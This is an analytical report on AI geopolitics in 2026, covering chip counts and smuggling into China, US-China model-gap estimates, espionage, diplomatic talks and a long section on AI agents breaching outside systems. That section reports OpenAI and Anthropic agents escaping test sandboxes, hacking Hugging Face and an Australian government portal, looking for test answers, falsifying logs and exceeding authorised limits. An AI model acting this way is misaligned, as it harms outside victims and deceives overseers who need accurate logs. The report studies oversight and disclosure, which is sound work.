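Chips leave sales and customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of fast memory limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Knowing about such a limit lets a nervous government rule out some of the possibilities it fears without inspecting any factory.

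Smuggling makes the totals much less certain. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many AI chips have been smuggled into China in two ways. One starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other estimates how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sells. The two methods give central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining them gives 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. The range runs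 from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end smuggled chips would make up most of that capacity.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any allowance for false allegations, 300,000 chips would imply a total of 3 million if they were a tenth of those smuggled, or 375,000 if they were 80 per cent. Still, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* had already concluded in June 2025 that smuggling probably undermined American controls significantly.

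Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. Epoch AI's estimate excludes rented chips, though renting them was generally legal under American rules when the estimate was made. The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless suppliers have to identify their customers. Such a rule would cover firms under American influence, but not Huawei's own data centres.

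### Why hardware does not show use

A government that knew exactly how many chips a rival had would still not know how the rival was using them. The same building can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run a model for an army. Epoch AI often cannot find out who rents a site, because AI companies and landlords keep their contracts secret.

AI models need large sites for training but not for use. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a single cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Satellite images can therefore reveal where a rival might be training its next model, but they are of little use for finding the command posts where its officers already use the last one. Misreading in a crisis may depend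 more on where models are used than on where they are trained.

Hardware is also a poor guide to ability, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, an unchanged data centre could do as much after two years as one with 9 to 3,600 times its computing power could do at the start. A government that measured only the hardware could not tell where in that range a rival fell.

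### Papers, people and boasts

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He wrote to Stalin that the silence meant secret work on a bomb, and he was right. If a group of productive AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that might reveal a secret project in the same way. But frontier developers already hide many of their methods from commercial competitors, so a lack of publications is now weaker evidence of a secret project.

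Staff movements may be more useful. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Staff movements would become less informative if AI systems did most of the research.

Companies also publish a great deal about their models, but they want to impress customers and investors, and sometimes their own government. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares several claims about Chinese hardware with technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates. One is the food-delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Analysts can work out whether that many chips could train the model in the time available, but this doesn't establish whether Meituan used only those chips.

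### Tests of released models

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign governments can download the models and test them. CAISI (2026), the US testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it closer to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was weaker in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

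CAISI also reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder suggested that the agency probably had a political agenda, and noted that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap. Britain's AI Security Institute later found the gap shrinking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Two other reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) comes from China Daily, a state-run newspaper.

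| When in 2026 | Whose estimate | Chinese models behind by | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best public American models |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 per cent | Performance scores; the gap was 9 per cent in May |
| July | UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Leading Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed models; the gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |
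| October | China Daily | About 3 per cent | The top models of each country |
| November | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 months | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November | Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months | Open-weight models and the frontier, after new limits on chips and copying |

Percentage gaps between American and Chinese models are almost useless for comparing one month with another, because they depend on the test. In late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28 per cent lower. Seven weeks earlier, China Daily had put the gap at 3 per cent. New American models account for some of the increase, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, and the two figures may never have measured the same thing.

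A lag in months is easier to interpret because it measures how long ago an American model could do what the Chinese model does now. It still depends on the choice of tests, and a developer that trains its model on well-known test questions will look closer to the frontier than it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists measuring the American lead among its open research questions. Even so, the estimates of four to nine months all put Chinese developers less than a year behind in 2026.

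That range matters because supporters of a long American lead want time to slow down safely, and four months would give them much less than nine. Officials who believed the October headline might think they had no time to slow down.

A country can also learn about its rivals' AI by testing its own models. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers observe that once frontier models have an ability, cheaper, foreign and open-weight models reliably acquire it soon afterwards. So if CAISI finds that an unreleased American model can break into hospital networks, American officials can expect Chinese models to be able to do so within months. This works only for the leading country, because Chinese testers can't forecast the American frontier by examining models that are behind it.

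### Open, closed and hidden models

How much outsiders can learn depends mostly on how a developer releases its model. If the developer publishes the weights, a foreign laboratory can run the model on its own machines and repeat a test thousands of times without the developer knowing. The laboratory can also remove the safeguards and train the model further to see what a determined criminal could make it do. When CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about V4 Pro, any competent laboratory can download the model and test it.

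Most leading American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's public service. The developer can see a tester's questions, block the account or change the model during a test. The model's safeguards also hide part of what it can do. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns that the safeguard works but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. American and British officials can avoid these limits because OpenAI and Anthropic have given them early access to new models, but Chinese officials have no such arrangement.

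Outsiders can therefore examine China's AI models closely but only roughly estimate how many chips it has. They can map American data centres in detail but have only a customer's access to the models running there.

Outsiders can hardly test a model that its developer uses only inside the company or that an army runs on a classified network. Such a model may be months ahead of any public one and may be used for the most dangerous work, such as research on its own successor. Published estimates of China's lag behind the United States compare released models, so they would be too high if China held back much more than the United States, and too low if the United States held back much more.

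### Accidents and spies

An accident can expose a hidden system, as the 1979 anthrax leak did. When agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, every government learned that such agents could act together by the hundreds and falsify logs. Governments also learned how OpenAI behaved after a failure, which they could not have learned from a test. In the hospital case, the hospital's logs might be the best evidence in China about an unreleased American agent.

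Such evidence shows only that a system did something once. It may reveal little about how often the system would do it again or what else it could do. Accidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because a developer that monitors its agents carefully will find more of them. A victim that learns something valuable may prefer to study it quietly instead of asking the other government for an explanation.

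Espionage can reveal what satellites and tests miss, including internal models, safety results and leaders' plans. Its effect on a race depends on what the spy finds. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, helped the Soviet Union catch up by giving Moscow accurate details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed its design. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who worked for Britain, reported in the early 1980s that Soviet leaders really feared an American surprise attack. Many accounts credit him with persuading Western leaders to be more careful, although historians disagree about how serious the danger was.

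Information about what a rival's leaders think and intend, the kind Gordievsky supplied, is the rarest. Balakrishnan and colleagues name modelling individual decisions as one of the two main obstacles to predicting political events, and say that intentions are hard to work out even with good classified intelligence. Spying on an AI company has a further drawback, because anyone with enough access to read its internal test results may also be able to copy its model weights, and the company cannot tell which an intruder came for.

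### What governments still lack

Egan and colleagues doubt that the US government has enough situational awareness even of American models. In November 2025 it relied largely on companies to share information voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly gave CAISI and its British counterpart early access to their main models, but the documents Google and xAI published with their latest models did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government.

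Companies also have reasons to share less. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 would often try to contact the police or journalists about serious misconduct by users when testers encouraged it to take initiative. Critics attacked the company, and later tests found similar behaviour in several competitors' models. Another developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Openness could also hurt governments that exchange incident notices, since the one that looks hardest for accidents will have the most to report and may appear more reckless.

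Egan and colleagues would make CAISI the lead agency on AI risk and fund it at $59.2 million a year, several times its present budget. The European Union's AI Office already employed more than 100 experts. They also want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, and they want officials to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system fails. The report is mainly about American preparedness, but it also recommends working with other countries, including adversaries, on responding to AI incidents as they happen.

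In the 2026 paper, Barnett goes further and wants companies to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips to the government. He suggests that inspectors could work permanently at AI developers, as they do at American nuclear plants. Without such oversight, he warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. He also wants governments to track AI progress abroad and locate chips, including through location-reporting devices built into new ones.

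Barnett thinks governments have limited time to do this. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so tracking is feasible for now. It will become harder as chips spread to more countries and developers learn to train one model across many small sites. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and not everyone will share that aim. But a government that wanted only to avoid surprises would need much of the same information.

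Knowledge also has to reach the people who make decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes CRITIC, a system American officials set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She proposes a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities, along with a dedicated body to track adversaries' progress. In the hospital case, a nine-hour delay inside Washington would matter more than any gap in satellite coverage.

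### Watching that looks like targeting

Information that reassures a government about a rival's AI projects can also help it attack them. Analysts estimating a data centre's capacity record the locations of its substation, cooling towers and backup generators, which a saboteur would also want to know. Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if rivals can both see and disrupt each other's projects. A developer that finds a foreign intruder on its network therefore has good reason to suspect sabotage as well as spying.

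The U-2 caused the same suspicion. In July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying, and a year later the United States began flying over Soviet territory without permission. The flights corrected the mistaken American belief in a bomber gap. But a summit in Paris collapsed after Soviet forces shot down one of the planes in May 1960. Moscow had reason to object to the flights, because photographs used to count missiles can also be used to target them.

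Supporters of agreed transparency reply that governments would have less need to spy if they told each other more. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit strategic nuclear weapons and promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance. Barnett cites the later START treaties, under which the two sides allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He proposes that governments share the locations of their major data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities.

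Declaring the locations of large data centres would probably reveal little, since anyone can buy pictures of the largest sites. The locations would mainly be useful as a baseline. If each government had declared its large data centres, a rival that saw an undeclared one in a satellite image would have reason to ask about it and a channel for doing so. A declaration could name the operator and the total computing capacity without showing where the power lines run.

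Updates on internal capabilities would be much more valuable, because governments could otherwise get this information only by spying. They are also the hardest to check, and in a close race they could make both sides hurry. China, which is weaker in chips, might object to them for the reasons its scholars give against nuclear openness. Agreed transparency let the United States and the Soviet Union settle some questions without espionage, though they continued to spy on each other. Two governments could begin with questions whose answers each can check, such as how much computing capacity a declared site has or how a published model performs on an agreed test.

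## How AI developers behaved under competitive pressure

Accidents provide some of the best evidence about unreleased AI agents. During 2026, agents run by at least three American companies got into other organisations' computers without permission. If competition rewards safety, we would expect developers to find such accidents early, tell the victims promptly and slow down when their controls fail. OpenAI and Anthropic usually found and reported the accidents late, but both then held back some of their work.

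### Who knew, and when

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A month earlier, an experimental OpenAI model researching spending on medicines got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

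According to PBS, Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April, during tests that should have had no internet access. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* describes another case, from January, and adds that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

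The delays in the table run from the start of each incident to the developer's first notice to the victim. For Anthropic's fourth incident, the delay runs to the public announcement. A dash means the news reports give no date.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Victim told | Public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 10 days |
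| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 88 to 117 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | – | 9 September | 221 to 251 days |
| OpenAI and the German-language wiki | – | – | – | Early September, from Reuters | – |
| Meta's test breach | – | – | – | By 26 August | – |

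Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* repeats the 84-day figure for Medicare, which combines an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament put the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. local time on 19 June and the email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, so the true interval was about 83 days.

### Where the time went

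Most of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI knew about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which sets out the tabled documents, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that.

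OpenAI found the June breach only because the more damaging Hugging Face incident in July prompted it to review earlier training and tests. The same review found activity on the sites of three other Australian public bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Yet the email still said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, but maintained that the model had not accessed individual patient records.

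A short notice in August, marked as unconfirmed, would have let the Australians start investigating almost a month sooner and probably would have been no less accurate. For comparison, California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, although a breach this mild might not count as one.

The last nine days were mostly Australia's responsibility. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. Nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September, after a ministerial aide pointed out that "we will get asked when they were advised".

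Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI has a team there. If a warning can fail to reach the right people there, an American company that discovered a breach of a Chinese ministry would be even less likely to know whom to contact.

The Hugging Face case shows a different failure. People inside OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier, but their knowledge did not reach those who could have stopped the tests, as a security culture is supposed to ensure. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. On 5 July the company opened a security incident, made repairs and then resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident did not know the significance of what the internal team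 had seen.

OpenAI's next alarm came on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had caught the intruder, reported it to the police and published an account without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and acknowledged its role on 21 July.

Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, found the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations the following Monday. But the earliest breach was about three months old by then. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three victims had not noticed anything.

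Such accidents are hard to find among ordinary tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into outside systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The review missed a batch of sessions that later led to the fourth incident.

In the hospital case, the American developer noticed the escape within two and a half hours. These real cases took longer to notice: eight days for Hugging Face, up to 54 days for Medicare, about three months for the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents and at least six months for its fourth. A shorter reporting deadline would therefore have removed only part of these delays, and better monitoring of tests would have removed more.

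None of this proves that competition caused the accidents. CNA reports that Anthropic called its first three incidents an "operational failure", after a mistake gave the models internet access. OpenAI blames weak safeguards, missed signals and training that sometimes rewarded cheating. It has not said that a rival or a deadline influenced its decision not to stop its tests in June, though a company under less pressure might have stopped them.

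### What brought the incidents into the open

Customers do not appear to have prompted any of these disclosures. Hugging Face published first in its own case. OpenAI disclosed the German-language wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach to the public at the United Nations on 24 September, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI apologized a few days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

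OpenAI's admission of its role in the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later. Volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's study mostly copied rivals' choices, good or bad, and Anthropic seems to have copied a good one. Lowenstein Sandler sensibly says that the two companies' disclosures, made nine days apart, are not enough to establish an industry pattern.

A larger set of cases suggests that slow disclosure is common. Manifold Security, an AI security vendor, compiled 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that half took 70 days or more to become public after the agent's first action. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 per cent named the exact model and version. The list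 excludes incidents that companies have kept secret, so the typical delay across all incidents is probably longer.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. None of them covered the Medicare breach, although the company had known about it for at least five weeks. OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on what it calls its "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Some delay in publishing is justified because criminals could exploit a weakness before the victim repairs it, but the same risk is a reason to tell the victim privately at once.

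Victims may also want to keep a breach quiet. Two days after OpenAI published its framework, an official at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach unless both sides agreed. Staff in the minister's office worried that OpenAI might announce it first. A government that found a foreign agent in a more sensitive system would have stronger reasons for secrecy.

### What it cost the companies

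David Sacks has argued that liability gives AI companies enough reason to be careful. OpenAI's accidents did bring legal trouble. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the break-in at Hugging Face, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was behind it, but its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

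After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal, the company promised money for cyber defences and a task force with independent experts. The government planned to seek stricter safety, transparency and reporting requirements for AI companies and intends to pass a law on AI safety standards in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that companies should report incidents promptly, fully and to the right people, and that OpenAI had not. Yet government sources thought it unlikely that the company had broken existing law.

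Services Australia had to take its portal offline, investigate and consider retiring the service. OpenAI faced some consequences, but most came from governments and only after the incident became public. This gives developers a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason not to disclose accidents that nobody else has noticed.

### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Competition influenced Anthropic's safety policy more directly. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. An earlier version promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

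A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while a less careful one continues, the world may get the same dangerous system from a worse developer. But if every company adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race, however worried they all were. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rival's capability similarly takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

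This is the clearest case here of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of its rivals. It concerns a future decision, though, and doesn't show that Anthropic shortened a test or released a model it considered unsafe.

### Pauses and a shelved release

The companies' conduct later in the year fits less well with a simple race to the bottom. After discovering its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) also accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

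In August OpenAI went further, pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. The company attributed its tighter safeguards to the breach and, separately, to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model.

Another pause followed in September. OpenAI said it would, with some exceptions, stop training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which AI companies' own agents had probed US government sites.

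Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The decision is the strongest evidence that a developer will give up a product for safety, because no outside accident involving that model had forced it. It is also consistent with the argument that customers reward reliability, since a business has little use for an agent that ignores its instructions.

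That commercial incentive is weaker for models a company uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach and the one that entered the Medicare portal were both research models that OpenAI never intended to release, so no customer could have rejected them. Competition may therefore make developers careful about what they sell but leave them to decide for themselves how to run their riskiest tests.

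Anthropic also slowed some work. Its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments and a halt to external cybersecurity tests. This is narrower than the temporary halt in training described in an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The immediate cause of the slowdown was Anthropic's own incidents, which it had found because of OpenAI's incidents.

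These measures cost money and gave other American companies time to catch up. But the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks, while estimates in 2026 put leading Chinese models about four to nine months behind the American frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore pause for weeks and still expect to be ahead of China. Their behaviour does not show whether they would accept a delay long enough to lose that lead, the situation Anthropic's February policy addresses.

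### Calls to slow down together

A company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do has reason to ask for co-ordination. AI company staff called for it in a letter in July 2026, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei did so on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry co-ordinate its pace, and that governments co-operate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these unilaterally.

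Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Such support is to be expected if the companies are in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where each side prefers restraint as long as the others join in. Sacks's reply that the companies needed nobody's permission to slow down overlooks each company's need for assurance that the others will slow down too.

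However, a company gives up very little by saying that everyone should slow down, and a leading company might also like an agreement that kept smaller rivals from catching up. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of its intentions, because outsiders can check whether the evaluators arrive and what the company lets them see.

According to ETV Bharat, Meta head Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that a company can restrain itself without an agreement, but it does not show that a rival would do the same, or that Meta would have waited if the delay had threatened its business.

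The companies' next joint step was much weaker than Amodei's proposal. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor might catch a company that ignores alarms like the one in June. But the accord does not require companies to notify regulators, so a company could comply and still not tell a victim for months.

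### How far outsiders can check the companies' accounts

Most of these dates and explanations come from the companies themselves. A developer decides which test records to search and when it officially "knew" about a breach.

Independent investigators have checked part of the record. METR, a research firm that tests AI models, produced a 91-page report on the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI gave it only some of its data. METR's investigation of Anthropic has broader terms, which let it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can continue only if both sides agree, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

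These incidents are only a handful of cases, nearly all at two companies and within one year. Even a perfect account of them would not show how developers behave when an accident threatens their survival, or when their government wants them to keep quiet.

All the developers in the table are American, but that is not evidence that Chinese developers have had fewer accidents or handled them worse. Under China's rules, companies send incident reports to the authorities, so a Chinese company could report an escaped agent within an hour and nobody abroad would hear about it unless the Chinese government passed on the warning.

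## The United States and China on AI, 2023 to 2026

Washington and Beijing have held talks on AI since 2023, with long interruptions. Whether they would warn each other about AI accidents depends partly on these talks. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel, but at the end of November there was no public sign that the channel was usable.

### From Woodside to Lima

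Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. They announced no joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, though press reports had predicted one. They also agreed to restore military contacts that China had broken off after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

The United States and China held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no concrete results in the two governments' accounts and described the meeting as more about "setting up the table".

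Biden and Xi got further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance. It also covers only the final order, so a president could still base the decision on a false alarm from early-warning software. But both governments published the commitment in almost the same words, so each can hold the other to it.

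### Contacts outside government

Official AI talks then stopped for more than two years. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), called the gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents frontier systems were causing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical co-operation alongside competition.

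Experts kept meeting in the meantime. The consensus text from an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy describes AI as posing "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" and notes that both countries see AI as a core source of future economic competitiveness (National Committee on US-China Relations, 2025). Another series, which began in 2023, is a Track 1.5 dialogue, meaning that it includes both officials and private experts. It met for the third time in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda (MLex, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*, 2026).

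Such meetings can show each side what worries the other. Freeman and McFarland gave unofficial contacts some of the credit for General Milley's successful call in 2020. But the participants cannot commit a government to answer a message at any hour. What they learn may also not be passed on, since CSET found no American office that kept track of these dialogues.

### The Beijing summit and its two meanings

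Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after the visit, China's Foreign Ministry announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington presented a list of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship, and each meant something different by stability. For AI, the ambiguity helped at first by letting officials start talking without settling what the talks were for. It would be less useful in an emergency, when both sides need to know what they have agreed to do.

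Chinese observers also disagreed about why the talks were happening. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the summit had given AI "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects for co-operation promising. State media and other commentators were more suspicious. According to Asia Times (2026), they claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI despite the talks, which it did in November.

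Reuters reported in July that the Trump administration's first official AI talks with China would take place before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

### The American proposal

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system on 20 September, during economic talks in Manhattan with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, and he presented the plan as a line of communication rather than a treaty.

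The phrase "national security events" does not specify whose security counts. An American AI agent that disabled a Chinese hospital would endanger the United States only if Beijing took the incident for an attack. An official in Washington who read the phrase too literally could therefore decide not to send a notice in the kind of case the channel is meant for.

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to renegotiate those controls. This made an agreement easier, since neither side had to trade safety measures for chips. China's negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad" but did not respond publicly to the proposal. Within five days, Beijing accepted a channel in principle.

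### One agreement with two names

The White House published the results of Xi's visit late on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry published its version the next day. The table compares the American wording, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
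|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Topic | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

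Apart from the names, the passages on the dialogue and the channel are nearly identical, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. The terms differ mostly for political reasons, because Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence". But superintelligence in the researchers' sense does not exist yet, so if "SI" is read that way, there would be no "SI incidents" to discuss over the channel.

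Nobody in Washington seems to intend that reading, but the White House text applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them. An official who wanted to keep quiet about an embarrassing accident could argue that the system involved was too ordinary to qualify. The Accident Measures Agreement of 1971 was clearer because it named the events that required a notice.

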